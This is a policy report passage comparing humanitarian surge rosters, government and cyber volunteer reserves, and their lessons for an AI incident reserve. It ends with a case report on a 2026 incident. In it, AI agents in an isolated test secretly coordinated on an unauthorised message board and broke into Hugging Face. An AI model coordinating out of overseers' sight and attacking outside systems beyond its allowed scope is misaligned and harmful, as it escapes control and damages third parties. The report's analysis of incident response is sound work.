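The clearest damage was to salaried American teams. Miolene (2025), citing five people close to the matter, reports in *Scoop* that USAID's humanitarian bureau lost about 500 contractors, nearly 40% of its team, in January 2025. Fortune's *Trump administration recalling almost all USAID workers worldwide* (2025) reports that by early February the government had also stopped deploying rapid-response teams for contagious diseases, including to an Ebola outbreak in Uganda. After a magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck Myanmar on 28 March, CSIS, a Washington research institute, described the American response as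 slow and considerably limited. It expected help that had once arrived within hours or a day to take much longer, if it came at all.

### Standing teams compared with rosters

Before these cuts, agencies mainly used rosters, but people in the sector tended to favour standing teams. Moutou (2016), in *Eleven Ways to Transform Surge Capacity in the Humanitarian Sector*, summarised two studies of surge, reporting that standing teams were "seen to be most effective" because their staff were available immediately. The agency also doesn't have to negotiate their release. Timmins and colleagues add that these staff can often stay longer than people borrowed from within the organisation.

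The main objection to keeping paid staff on standby is the cost. Timmins and colleagues counted only about 340 full-time staff employed for rapid deployment among the 144,000 employees of 13 of the largest international charities, or 0.24%. Smaller organisations would find it harder to pay for standby staff.

The cost of a standing team per month of deployment depends heavily on how often its members deploy. As a rough calculation, suppose a specialist costs $15,000 a month, about the value of a month's loan to WHO in 2017. Employing that person all year costs $180,000, which is $30,000 per month of deployment if they deploy for half the year and $150,000 if they deploy for a tenth of it. A roster operator would pay $15,000 per month of deployment in either case, plus the cost of keeping the roster. The calculation exaggerates the difference somewhat, because WHO's figure includes travel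 and allowances that a person at home doesn't need. For rare events the roster would still be far cheaper, unless members of the standing team had other useful work between deployments.

Standing teams are also less available than their name suggests, because agencies often send them to long-running emergencies. If the 340 people at the 13 charities spent the usual 50% to 80% of the year deployed, between 68 and 170 of them would be free on an average day, or about five to 13 per charity. They may not include the specialist a new emergency needs.

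"Most effective" is the opinion of people in the sector, not a measured result, and they may have compared well-funded teams with neglected rosters. The agencies that reported most success with rosters often used only former staff or consultants whom they had called on repeatedly. They employed people to talk to members regularly and keep up with their personal circumstances, such as a new baby or a new job. Agencies that spent less on this reported less success. The agencies were judging themselves, and the richer ones may have had other advantages, but it is plausible that keeping in touch with members helped, because an outdated list wastes time at the start of an emergency.

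Smith likewise found that rosters need continuing investment in screening and management. An operator has to pay for that work even in years with few incidents, when donors are least interested. But a roster can survive a year with little funding more easily than a standing team can, because its list of vetted experts stays useful for a while after the money stops, whereas members of a disbanded team have to find other jobs.

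Most agencies already combine a few full-time responders with a roster. The full-time staff can deploy on the first day and find out what the emergency requires, while the roster's managers look for specialists and try to get them released and funded. If that takes eight weeks, the first team has to either stay that long or leave before its replacements arrive.

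## Trials of shared rosters and the work of matching

Aid agencies can lend specialists to one another as well as to the UN. The Start Network tested this in a three-year project, Transforming Surge Capacity, which it launched in January 2015 with British government money. Eleven agencies, including ActionAid, Save the Children and Islamic Relief, built joint rosters in Pakistan, the Philippines and the wider Asian region. A member that lacked a specialist in an emergency could then borrow one from another member.

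### Eleven deployments from three rosters

*Transforming Surge Capacity Project Evaluation* (Sutton, Flint and colleagues, 2018) reports that the project listed about 600 people on its rosters, trained 652 and deployed 11. The counts for the separate rosters add up to 611. All the deployments took place in roughly the last 12 months of the project, so the rates below are roughly annual.

| Roster | Listed | Deployments | Highest possible rate | Spending on the roster | Spending per deployment |
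|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 444 | 6 | 1.4% | £120,000 | £20,000 |
| Asian region | 50 | 4 | 8.0% | £96,000 | £24,000 |
| Pakistan | 117 | 1 | 0.9% | £120,000 | £120,000 |
| All three | 611 | 11 | 1.8% | £336,000 | £30,500 |

The regional roster came close to RedR Australia's 10%, while the national ones fell far short. The regional roster was also the shortest, and it concentrated on technical staff in six fields, according to Start Network's *Go Team Asia facilitates collaboration between Christian Aid and Muslim Aid*. After a cyclone in India, for example, a logistics specialist working for Save the Children in Nepal spent two weeks with Christian Aid. A short list of people with particular skills may be easier to match than a long general one, though four deployments are weak evidence for this.

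The training total includes 308 people who took a mindfulness course for coping with stress. The project trained 136 people in the Philippines, so at most 31% of the roster there had taken its training.

Sutton and colleagues mainly blame the timetable. Head offices had designed the project with little input from national organisations, and country teams spent most of the first year getting them involved. The project delivered about 82% of its outputs in its final year. Some national organisations doubted that a roster was the right place to start, but felt unable to change the plan because they had to report against targets agreed with the donor.

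The evaluators expected the national rosters to become cheaper than flying in international staff within two to three years, because a national deployment costs about two-thirds less. But their model assumed 10 or 20 deployments a year, and no roster made more than six, so the savings would take longer to appear, if they appeared at all.

### Thirty requests and twelve specialists

The CDAC Network has more than 30 member organisations and promotes better communication with people caught up in disasters. Since 2014, NORCAP has run a roster with the network of specialists who help aid agencies inform survivors, hear their complaints and act on them. The consultant de Serrano (2018) reviewed the roster for the network in *Assessment of Surge Capacity for Communication and Community Engagement*.

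The media charity Internews had an unvetted list of several hundred possible candidates. The network's roster manager cut the list to 46, and NORCAP invited 26 of them to apply. Twenty applied, and all of them joined. By early 2018 the roster had 18 members, and NORCAP classed only 12 of them as specialists in communicating with communities.

NORCAP had by then recorded 30 requests from UN agencies for that specialism. De Serrano also lists 24 posts that standby partners had filled in this and related fields, 19 of them through NORCAP or the Norwegian Refugee Council. The two counts cover different jobs, so they don't give a success rate. Filling these posts took significantly longer than the standby partners' average of 25 days from request to deployment. People she consulted also said most of the candidates partners proposed were unsuitable.

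### Where a request gets stuck

These delays are examples of a brokering gap, in which an office needs someone, a suitable person is on a list, and nobody connects them in time. A request can fail at any of five points, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

An office has to know that the roster exists before it can use it. Neither evaluation measured how many offices knew, so the evidence is indirect. In one of the Start Network's pilots, the charity CARE trained advisers on gender in emergencies but struggled to deploy them, partly because managers did not know what such an adviser could do. Managers who don't know this have no reason to look for a roster of advisers. Islamic Relief wrote the regional roster into its country offices' emergency plans, where the people who will need it can at least see it.

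The CDAC roster had well-documented trouble with job descriptions. Country offices sent vague requests, and agencies used at least nine labels for overlapping kinds of work. Partners saw "communication" in a job title and proposed people from media and public information, when the office might have wanted someone to set up a complaints system or coordinate a dozen agencies. Roster managers search their databases by label, so they can also miss a suitable person filed under a different one. The Red Cross and Red Crescent federation dropped "communication" from its job title, expanded the description, and began to attract people experienced in organising communities. A request for "an AI safety expert" could similarly bring a policy specialist to a company that needs someone to read an agent's logs.

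The office may also prefer people it already knows, though the evidence is again indirect. Members of the CDAC Network kept their own lists, and Internews was advertising in early 2018 for posts much like those on the shared roster. Agencies described the same habit to Timmins and colleagues. This preference is reasonable when nobody has time to check a stranger, especially if the office doubts the vetting. Some specialists did doubt it, because NORCAP had turned down applicants they respected and they thought it lacked the expertise to judge them. Meeting beforehand seems to help. One participant in the regional project told Sutton and colleagues that agencies in Cox's Bazar began working together faster because their staff already knew each other from the project's training.

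Once the office has chosen an expert, it and the lender have to agree on whose contract and insurance apply. In 2014 the CDAC Network, Internews and NORCAP drafted an agreement on their roles but never signed it. They had also hoped to lend people to organisations outside the UN, but when they tried to send someone to a national organisation in South Sudan, they ran into concerns about duty of care, the employer's responsibility for a worker's safety. Lenders have reason to be cautious, since one expert kidnapped while on loan to a UN agency sought compensation and won. Standby partners already have agreements with UN agencies, covering these matters, but they would need new ones for other borrowers, and these take a long time to negotiate.

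The parties must also agree on whom the borrowed person represents. De Serrano's *Transforming Surge Capacity UN/INGO Collaboration*, a companion study for the Start Network, warns against "double-hatting", where someone works for the network and their own employer at once. The problem would be more serious for an AI specialist on loan from a rival developer, who could learn things during an investigation that their employer would like to know.

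Finally, the employer has to release the expert. CARE struggled to find people to cover its advisers' normal jobs. Most of the Start Network agencies in the project had rarely lent staff to the UN because they had too few to spare, and many charities feared that the UN would hire their people away.

A request can easily fail even if each step usually works. Suppose each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others. Only about 33% of needs would then end in a deployment (0.8⁵), and perfecting one step would raise that to just 41%. The 80% figure is invented, but an operator who improves only the vetting may similarly see little change.

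### What a broker does

The Global Shelter Cluster, which coordinates agencies providing emergency shelter, planned in unusual detail how to borrow staff from companies. Its *Deployment Procedure*, an undated chart, covers companies in the Disaster Resource Partnership, a World Economic Forum scheme. The partnership's secretariat does most of the matching.

Before any disaster, the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation signs an agreement with the Forum on roles, responsibilities and procedures. Candidates from the companies are then vetted and trained. When a disaster strikes and the humanitarian agencies in the country ask the federation to lead the shelter work, the federation alerts the secretariat, which gives the companies time to prepare. Aid agencies in the country are also told that the roster exists, which addresses the problem of offices that have never heard of it.

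An agency that wants an expert sends terms of reference to the secretariat through a website or the cluster's coordinator. A coordinator in the country could improve a vague request before it goes further, but the chart does not assign anyone that job. The secretariat circulates the request to the roster and collects the profiles of people who are qualified, interested and available. It checks availability at the time of the request, when the answer is most likely to be right. The agencies then choose from the profiles.

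From then on the agency deals directly with the company or the individual. This involves the employer, which should make it easier to get the person released, but the broker steps back just as the parties must agree on a contract and insurance. If the original agreement didn't settle these, they could still delay the deployment. After the person has gone, the secretariat can arrange replacements, and an independent reviewer later assesses the response, including the use of company staff. The chart is a plan and doesn't show how often anyone followed it.

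### Whether time or demand explains the results

The small number of deployments in the Start Network's pilots may have had little to do with brokering. The rosters were new. Seven agencies formed the regional group in 2015, according to Start Network's *International NGOs collaborating on humanitarian surge in Asia*, but its roster opened only in late 2016. One year is also too short to measure rare events. If the Pakistani roster averaged three independent deployments a year over the long run, it would still make one or none in about one year out of five. Deployments tend to cluster, as when three people went to the same typhoon response in the Philippines in December 2016, which makes a single year even less reliable.

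More time might not have been enough. The CDAC roster was about four years old when de Serrano reviewed it, and it had shrunk. Its initial British and Norwegian funding had ended, a key member of NORCAP's staff had left, and neither partner had given it much attention since.

Weak demand is another possible explanation. Sutton and colleagues note that the project had no chance to make several deployments to one large disaster. But CHS Alliance's *Tracking humanitarian surge response* (2018) follows six crises during the project, from the Nepal earthquake to the flight of the Rohingya. The rosters came too late for the earthquake but not for the Rohingya crisis, when WHO borrowed dozens of experts for its office in Cox's Bazar. The project's own contribution there is unclear, because the evaluators mention regional deployments to the Rohingya response in one place but list only India and Nigeria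 as destinations for the four regional deployments.

However, agencies do not always turn to a roster in a crisis. Eleven agencies responded to the 2016 typhoon, and they may have needed only three people from the roster because they had enough of their own. The evaluators do not report how many requests the rosters received. If there were 12, the brokers did very well and demand was low, but if there were 50, most requests failed. Without that number, the late start and modest demand could together explain the result, so a brokering gap in these pilots is plausible but unproven.

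The case is much stronger for the CDAC roster. De Serrano describes demand for its specialists as low compared with other fields, but 30 requests is a lot for 12 people. The delays and unsuitable candidates came after offices had asked for help, so a lack of demand can't explain them. Better brokering can find specialists faster, but it can't fix a shortage of them, which was probably part of the problem. Some people in the field thought that only 15 or 20 people in the world understood the whole job.

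### What a pilot can prove without a comparison group

The Start Network's pilots had no comparison group of similar offices that faced similar emergencies without a shared roster. But a handful of successful deployments is enough to show that sharing is possible, and in the pilots, agencies with different pay, contracts and personnel rules kept joint lists and sent people to one another.

The trials cannot prove that the rosters made help faster or better, because nobody knows what the agencies would have done otherwise. For example, one person sent to the typhoon response was a monitoring specialist with more than 20 years of humanitarian experience in the Philippines, and an agency might well have found her without a roster. Several members were also improving their own arrangements at the time, and Islamic Relief had set up a regional roster in 2014, before the project began.

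Opinion surveys don't fill this gap. Among respondents in Pakistan and the Philippines, 87% thought that the project had increased the speed "or potential speed" of a response, which a person could believe without having seen a deployment. Only 48% gave an example of better speed or quality. ActionAid, which led the project, also commissioned the evaluation, though Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that they had few responses to evaluate.

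Comparing results before and after the project is also problematic, because differences between crises could explain much of the variation. In the 2015 baseline survey, half of the agencies worked mainly with others during a response, while all 11 did so after the typhoon. CHS Alliance gives lower figures for two other responses, 50% for Hurricane Matthew in Haiti in 2016 and 71% for the Rohingya response in 2017. Haiti was outside the pilots, so its low figure is compatible with the project having helped elsewhere. The Rohingya response was inside the region that the project served, but the improvement there was much smaller than after the typhoon.

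A more informative trial need not be expensive. Operators could record when each request arrives, whether the office uses the roster or another route, and when the person chosen starts work. If enough offices took part, operators could give brokering help to a random half in the first year and to the rest in the second. Serious AI incidents may be too rare for such a trial, but an operator could run unannounced drills in which some companies have a broker and others have only the roster.

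### Brokering before a crisis

Operators can finish some brokering tasks in advance and shorten most of the others. After the 2018 review, for example, the CDAC Network prepared standard job descriptions for a technical officer, a coordinator and a senior adviser, which it finalised in 2019 (*Enhancing Surge Capacity in CCEA*). Agencies used them for a number of deployments but still needed help adapting them to different settings. The network then began a checklist to help response leaders decide which specialist they need. It also trained coordinators, including 25 people at a pilot course in Nairobi in 2020.

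The same division between early and late work applies to the other steps:

| Step | Before a crisis | After a request |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the roster exists | Put it in each office's emergency plan | Alert the offices affected |
| Describing the job | Write standard descriptions and a checklist | Add the language, place and particular problem |
| Trusting the candidate | Have specialists vet members; train them alongside likely borrowers | Send profiles and arrange a quick interview |
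| Contract and insurance | Sign an agreement on employment, liability and supervision | Check that it covers the risks of this posting |
| Employer's release | Agree who is on call and who covers their work | Confirm that the person can leave |

Release is the hardest of these to settle early, because an employer who has made a general promise may not keep it in a busy week. De Serrano recommends a rota for senior coordinators. Unlike a roster, a rota puts a named person on call for a set period, and the employer guarantees their availability. This asks more of employers but gives the broker one person to call instead of a long list to search. It works best for jobs that almost every response needs, since an employer is unlikely to keep a rare specialist free for an event that may never happen.

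A roster also needs paid staff to run it. De Serrano lists a roster manager's duties as maintaining relationships with member organisations, setting up duty-of-care procedures, writing guidance, getting people onto training courses and evaluating deployments. She warns against leaving this work to staff members' "spare time". NORCAP's difficulties after one person left suggest that at least two people need to know how a roster works.

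Before an AI incident, an operator could write separate job descriptions for preserving evidence, containing an agent and investigating a root cause. It could also agree confidentiality, liability and conflict-of-interest terms with developers and with the experts' employers. But the broker would still have to check for conflicts when an incident happens, because nobody can know in advance which developer's model will be involved.

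## Histories of government and cyber reserves

A standby partner has to negotiate pay, liability and release from work with each borrower and employer. A government can settle some of these by law when it sets up a reserve corps, which is a roster of people it appoints, trains and, where needed, clears for secret work before a crisis. It can also set activation conditions so strict that almost no event will meet them. Three American reserves and a European one made different choices on these points.

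### A reserve that Congress authorised but did not fund

In 2004 the US State Department created an office to plan and coordinate the rebuilding of countries after conflict, according to *Stabilization and Reconstruction* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. From 2005 the department developed three groups of civilians to send to crises abroad. The Active Response Corps and the Standby Response Corps drew on government employees. The Civilian Reserve Corps was to consist entirely of volunteers from outside the federal government.

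GAO found that the groups of government employees were short of staff and resources, partly because stabilisation was not a core mission of the agencies that employed them. The reserve could not begin because Congress had not passed the law the department needed to commit money. The department had also not fully defined the missions on which it would send people, which would have made it hard to decide whom to recruit.

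Congress removed the legal obstacle in October 2008 with an act that authorised a single Civilian Response Corps with active, standby and reserve components, but it did not then fund the reserve. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Peacekeeping/Stabilization and Conflict* (2011), the active and standby components were still being created in March 2011. The State Department later merged the coordinating office into a new bureau, which the service's *Peacekeeping and Stabilization Missions Abroad* describes as a "second generation" of the effort.

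The State Department would have had to recruit, vet and train outsiders for its reserve, although they would have drawn no federal salary between deployments. GAO reported the department's estimates of start-up costs for three fiscal years. Government employees already had salaries and had passed the government's hiring checks, which probably helps to explain why the components made up of them got further. A reserve of outside AI experts, such as the one since proposed in the United States, would also need money long before its first deployment.

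### Federal employees as a disaster reserve

The Surge Capacity Force avoids much of that expense by using existing government employees. Congress provided for it in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, so that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), could borrow staff in a catastrophe. Under the law, which DHS quotes in its plan for the force, the secretary of homeland security designates employees from the department's other branches and works with the heads of other agencies to designate some of theirs.

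According to DHS's *Surge Capacity Force*, the secretary also decides during a declared disaster whether FEMA needs the force, then authorises FEMA to deploy people. Any permanent, full-time federal employee up to grade GS-15, the top of the general pay scale, can volunteer. But Federal News Network's *DHS activates Surge Capacity Force as Helene batters southeast US* reports that a supervisor has to approve both when the employee joins and when the employee deploys. Deployments typically last no more than 45 days.

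The lending agency bears most of the cost. In a guide for volunteers, DHS (2023) explains that the home agency pays for the volunteer's usual 80 hours per two-week pay period, while FEMA reimburses overtime and approved expenses. An agency that lends someone for 45 days pays for about 257 hours of work it does not receive, which gives a busy supervisor a good reason to refuse. GAO found in 2015 that FEMA did not collect data on these salary costs, so the force looked cheaper than it was.

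The force has grown more slowly than FEMA planned. In January 2015 it had about 4,000 people, 26% of its target of 15,400, and FEMA had no plan for closing the gap. By 2023 it had 9,000 (Government Executive, *Biden administration soliciting volunteers throughout government to deploy for disaster response*, 2023), which was 58% of the 2015 target.

DHS first activated the force in 2012 for Hurricane Sandy, six years after Congress created it. Federal News Network reported that about 1,100 people helped with the response. DHS activated it again for Tropical Storm Harvey in August 2017 (FEMA, 2017), Hurricane Ian in 2022 and Hurricane Helene in 2024. Sources differ on whether it was also activated in 2023. Government Executive reported that the department had signed an activation memorandum for the Hawaii wildfires and Hurricane Idalia, but Federal News Network's report on Helene gave Ian as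 the previous activation. DHS therefore used the force for at least four natural disasters in its first 18 years.

In 2017 FEMA borrowed volunteers from agencies outside DHS for the first time and was not ready for them. The DHS inspector general investigated after a hotline complaint. *FEMA Needs to Effectively Designate Volunteers and Manage the Surge Capacity Force* (DHS OIG, 2020) found that FEMA had no clear commitment from the other agencies to take part and no roster of volunteers who could deploy quickly. FEMA also had no system for collecting data and feedback, so it could not tell how well the volunteers had performed.

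The force supplies extra staff more than expertise. Volunteers need no experience of emergency management, and FEMA gives them jobs such as processing survivors' applications for assistance. FEMA needs the help. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton, only 4% of its incident management workforce was available to deploy on 1 November 2024, according to the trade site HSToday. But GAO listed undertrained surge responders among the problems of that period.

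Many federal agencies have reduced their workforces since 2025, and GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) warns that staff cuts and poor planning may affect FEMA's readiness. The cuts probably also weaken the Surge Capacity Force, because the same agencies supply its volunteers. When the government shrinks, a reserve drawn from its staff is likely to shrink along with FEMA's own workforce.

### Michigan's unused volunteers

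Michigan's governor, Rick Snyder, proposed a volunteer corps of cybersecurity specialists in 2013. The state launched the Michigan Cyber Civilian Corps the following year with 33 recruits, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Fighting Cyberattacks With Volunteers* (2017). Snyder wanted the corps to respond to large attacks, such as one on the electric grid, and members could deploy only if the governor declared a state of cyber emergency.

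The claim that this rule kept the corps idle is well supported. Stateline's *Michigan governor signs volunteer cyber corps bill* (2017) reported that the corps had not deployed once in three years because no governor had declared such an emergency. The State of Michigan's *Michigan Cyber Corps Reboot 2016* (2017) and the House Fiscal Agency's *Cyber Civilian Corps Act* (2017), an analysis by the legislature's nonpartisan staff, describe the same condition. The National Governors Association's *Re-Envisioning State Cyber Response Capabilities* (2022) also attributes the corps's inactivity to the high threshold.

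In 2016 the state gave 32 members of the corps a course in handling incidents, and all 20 who took the certification exam passed. The corps had 59 members by July 2017. But the state still could not send them to help a single town hit by ransomware without declaring a cyber emergency.

Three years without a deployment isn't necessarily a failure for a reserve meant only for catastrophes. If a state expected one such emergency every 20 years, the reserve would have about an 86% chance of going unused in any three-year period. The stronger criticism of Michigan's rule is that it excluded smaller organisations that had incidents the volunteers could have helped with.

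### What Michigan's new law changed

The Michigan Legislature's *Cyber Civilian Corps Act* (2017) allowed the corps to respond without a governor-declared emergency. The act took effect on 24 January 2018, although Stateline gave the date as 26 October 2017. The corps's programme manager told Interlochen Public Radio (2017) in November 2017 that the corps could still respond only to a governor-declared emergency, which fits the January date.

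Under the act, the affected organisation asks for help and the state's technology department decides whether to send anyone. Each volunteer accepts in writing and may refuse for any reason. A deployment lasts seven days unless the department sets a different period or extends it. The act's definition of a cybersecurity incident covers actual and imminent threats to a system, including a weakness that someone could exploit. An organisation can therefore ask for help before establishing that an attack took place.

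The organisation texts a dispatcher at the state police's cyber command centre. Officials discuss whether the incident needs a criminal investigation and who should respond. If they agree to use the corps, its programme manager picks members by skill, location and availability. Humanitarian rosters also need this kind of broker, one person who knows the members and is responsible for matching them to requests.

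The corps then began to deploy, helping local governments three times in 2019, according to the House Fiscal Agency's *Michigan Cyber Civilian Corps Act* (2020). By June 2022 the National Governors Association put the total at "a handful" of deployments, the longest lasting two weeks, with some members working remotely. The state had also taken over management from Merit Network, an outside organisation, and membership had roughly doubled. Both changes may have contributed to the increase in deployments, but the corps could not have helped a town without the new law.

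The act also makes volunteers immune from claims for injury or damage if they act within their authority, are not grossly negligent and do not materially breach the volunteer agreement. The state may provide a lawyer and pay any damages. But it is not liable for volunteers' own injuries or property damage, so they have less protection than humanitarian experts whose standby partners buy insurance.

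Applicants to Michigan's cyber reserve have to show that their employer supports them, and they commit up to ten days a year to training and exercises. The benefit Michigan offers employers in return is staff with better skills and contacts. But an employer that agrees to ten planned days of training might still not release the same person during an attack, when it may want them to defend its own network.

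A state audit in September 2019 found that 35 of the 99 volunteers in Michigan's cyber corps had not undergone background checks, according to Lansing City Pulse's *Michigan's volunteer cyber corps expands despite critical audit report*. Two others had failed theirs and lost their status that April. The corps then removed dozens of inactive members. In 2022 it had just over 60 members, below the target of 200 that a state commission had recommended in 2016.

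The legislature amended the act in response. People with criminal records can now appeal to become advisers, who help remotely and do not deploy. Supporters wanted this option because very skilled specialists are rare and some are former hackers with convictions.

The amendments also addressed an objection that private companies would lose business to free volunteers. Supporters of the 2017 bill had replied that the corps would handle only disasters or very large attacks. Lawmakers later chose instead to limit its help to public bodies, non-profits and critical infrastructure such as utilities, which excluded ordinary businesses. This limit protects private companies' business while allowing the corps to respond to smaller incidents.

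In 2022 Wisconsin's programme had 216 volunteers, 62 of them designated incident responders. Between attacks, it offered free risk assessments to local bodies, and it was on course to spend as much time on these as on incidents. Federal grants had provided nearly $600,000 a year for training and equipment.

Help Net Security's *US states step up cyber defenses to protect local communities* (2026) reports on a guide, promoted by the University of California, Berkeley, that estimates the economic value of a state cyber corps at $1.4 million to $7.5 million a year before subtracting the programme's costs. The guide lists funding, staffing and long-term participation among the main difficulties. Michigan's corps, now called MiCyberCorps, was still recruiting in July 2026, according to the State of Michigan's *MiCyberCorps*.

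### Expert days that the EU buys in advance

The EU Cybersecurity Reserve buys commitments from companies instead of recruiting individuals. The Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, is its legal basis, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs it. ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025) describes the suppliers as managed security service providers, companies that protect and repair other organisations' systems. Suppliers must pass an assessment confirming that they are controlled by EU member states, their nationals, or owners from certain other countries.

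The European Commission is contributing €36 million over three years, or €12 million a year. If an expert day cost €1,500 and all the money went on expert days, the reserve could pay for 8,000 of them a year. A response by ten people over three working weeks uses 150 expert days, so this would cover about 53 such responses a year. The daily rate is an assumption and ENISA will have other costs, but the budget is probably enough for dozens of ordinary responses a year. It could run short in a crisis that hit many countries at once.

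A hospital or power company that wants a supplier's help through the EU's cyber reserve, at the EU's expense, has to persuade its national authorities first. Member states' cyber crisis authorities and computer security response teams submit the requests, and ENISA assesses them. EU institutions apply through their own response team, CERT-EU, and some countries outside the EU can also use the reserve. Incidents must be significant or large-scale, and the organisations helped include those in critical sectors such as health and energy. The extra level of approval protects a shared budget, but it means two public bodies must agree before a victim gets help.

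MLex's *Enisa takes charge of EU Cybersecurity Reserve, receives EUR36 million funding* (2025) reported that the reserve was due to become operational by late 2025. As of July 2026, ENISA's public description of the reserve mentioned no activation. This is weak evidence about the design, because the reserve was less than a year old and a victim might not want publicity.

The contracts may allow ENISA to convert unused expert days into preparedness services, which help organisations prevent attacks or practise their response. The EU then gets something for its money in a quiet year, but days that suppliers spend on exercises in spring are not available for an attack in autumn. Under a zero-hour arrangement, the EU would pay nothing in a quiet year but would have a weaker claim on the suppliers' time. Insurers also arrange panels of response firms before an incident, though for their own policyholders.

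### Trigger, money, liability and release

| | Civilian Response Corps, reserve component | Surge Capacity Force | Michigan corps | EU Cybersecurity Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Outside volunteers, never funded | 9,000 federal employees in 2023 | Just over 60 volunteers in 2022 | Companies |
| Trigger | Missions not fully defined in 2007 | Secretary's decision in a declared disaster | Governor's emergency at first; since 2018, a victim's request and the department's consent | Request from a public authority and ENISA's assessment |
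| Who pays | Congress was to pay | Home agency for salary, FEMA for overtime and expenses | State for training, and travel at its discretion; members unpaid | EU, in advance |
| Liability | Not tested | Presumably the usual rules for federal staff | Immunity except for gross negligence and similar exceptions | Presumably set by contract |
| Employer's release | Not tested | Supervisor approves each deployment | Employer's support needed to join | Supplier sells its staff's time |
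| Known uses | None | At least four disasters | None before 2018, three in 2019, "a handful" by 2022 | None reported by July 2026 |
| Fate | Not built | Still used in 2024 | Still recruiting | New |

Whether a reserve gets used probably depends more on how often the triggering event occurs, and how politically risky it is to declare, than on the seniority of the person who decides. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides whether to activate the Surge Capacity Force during a declared disaster, and American presidents declare disasters every year, so the secretary regularly has reason to consider it. Michigan's governor would have had to declare the state's first cyber emergency, and might have hesitated to alarm the public over one town's computers.

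Payment arrangements also affect whether employers release their staff. A federal agency that lends someone to FEMA loses the worker and still pays the salary, whereas a company in the EU reserve earns money by sending its staff, so it has a commercial reason to make them available, and presumably a contractual duty. A volunteer's employer in Michigan gets some training and goodwill, which may not be enough when it needs the volunteer itself. Paying for experts' time in advance is the most convincing solution, although the EU has yet to show that it works in a large attack.

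With only four cases, nobody can separate the effects of these design choices from those of political support. Governments that care about a reserve tend to give it both better rules and more money. Congress might have left the American civilian reserve unfunded because outside volunteers were a poor idea, or because few members wanted to pay for rebuilding other countries. Michigan's governor invented its corps and signed the law that rescued it, so another state without such support could copy the law and still see its corps decline.

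### What an AI reserve could copy

Michigan's request-based trigger would suit AI incidents because an affected organisation could ask for help while the cause was still unknown. The state's immunity rule, background checks and written agreements would also be useful, since an operator can put them all in place before an incident. The audit shows that someone has to verify this preparation, as a third of Michigan's listed volunteers had not completed their checks. A similar gap discovered during a crisis could leave a small AI roster with too few members ready to help.

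Using experts' idle time for preparation is also attractive when incidents may be rare, but it would create a conflict of interest. An expert who tested a developer's safeguards might later be asked to investigate why those safeguards failed. The operator could assign the two jobs to different people if it had enough of them.

The Surge Capacity Force is a poor template for specialist work. FEMA can quickly train a federal employee to process applications, but not to work out why an AI model misbehaved. Governments could still use their own staff to coordinate a response, keep records and deal with the public. The EU relies on an established industry of cyber responders, while the people best able to investigate an AI model may work for AI developers. The EU's ownership test would not exclude them, so an AI reserve would need to check separately for ties to the developer involved and its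 rivals. Michigan requires volunteers to avoid conflicts of interest on each deployment, and the same rule could disqualify most members of a small AI roster.

Michigan's corps has worried that volunteers might accidentally disturb evidence, although this had not happened by 2022. Written procedures reduce the risk but also prevent the corps from helping in some cases where it could speed up recovery. An AI roster would need to pay more attention to evidence, because the conflict between preserving it and recovering quickly would be greater after an incident that needed a root-cause investigation.

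The largest difference between responding to cyber incidents and AI incidents is access. A cyber responder usually works for the victim, who controls the damaged systems and wants the responder to see them. Michigan's volunteers can start once the victim has asked and the state has agreed. After an AI incident, the developer may control much of what the responder needs. A developer that requests help can provide access, but it also has an interest in what the expert finds.

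Confidentiality rules would have to change too. Michigan's volunteers sign agreements that protect information belonging to the state, its residents and the organisations the volunteers help. These agreements would not cover a developer based elsewhere that had not asked for help, so it could reasonably refuse access until it had an agreement of its own.

An AI reserve that helps victims would often need consent from both the victim and the developer. A government could sign access agreements with developers before an incident, or pass a law that requires them to cooperate.

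## Case reports: who was called in after the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, let outside researchers examine an incident in which its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. OpenAI had no roster to call on, and no American law required it to ask anyone. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophes, and a scientist from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their visit in enough detail to compare it with a humanitarian deployment.

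### How three researchers came to OpenAI

OpenAI had been running a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation from one another. About 1,200 of them began communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. It ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut them off. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were instances of an unreleased research model, and the rest were instances of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

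OpenAI invited the researchers, and it already knew METR well. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists OpenAI among the companies that had taken part in METR's pilot projects on risk assessment. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) noted that OpenAI was sharing information about internal incidents. OpenAI therefore didn't need to search a list of people it didn't know, which saved a good deal of time. Humanitarian offices also tend to call people they have worked with.

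METR and OpenAI agreed on the scope of the investigation on 29 July, and the researchers started work at OpenAI's San Francisco offices at 6:30 that evening. They started 16 days after the attack ended, much sooner than the six to eight weeks that UNHCR offices expect to wait. The comparison is somewhat unfair to UNHCR, because the researchers did not have to wait for a donor's decision or leave another job for six months. Two of the three worked for METR, the third was on contract to it, and METR counts investigating incidents among its projects.

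METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its usual policy. It accepted free credits for OpenAI's models, and the researchers estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. METR's position was therefore close to that of a standby partner, except that its experts did not work under OpenAI's direction. METR does not seem to have lacked money for the experts. According to its *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to mid-August, partly to investigate incidents.

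In six days the researchers used computing worth about as much as four six-month humanitarian postings. An investigator without METR's donors or OpenAI's credits would need someone else to pay for it.

### How two days became six

The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, mainly because the records it had given them were incomplete.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Estimated coverage of the agents' activity |
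|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | Roughly 30%, as measured later |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

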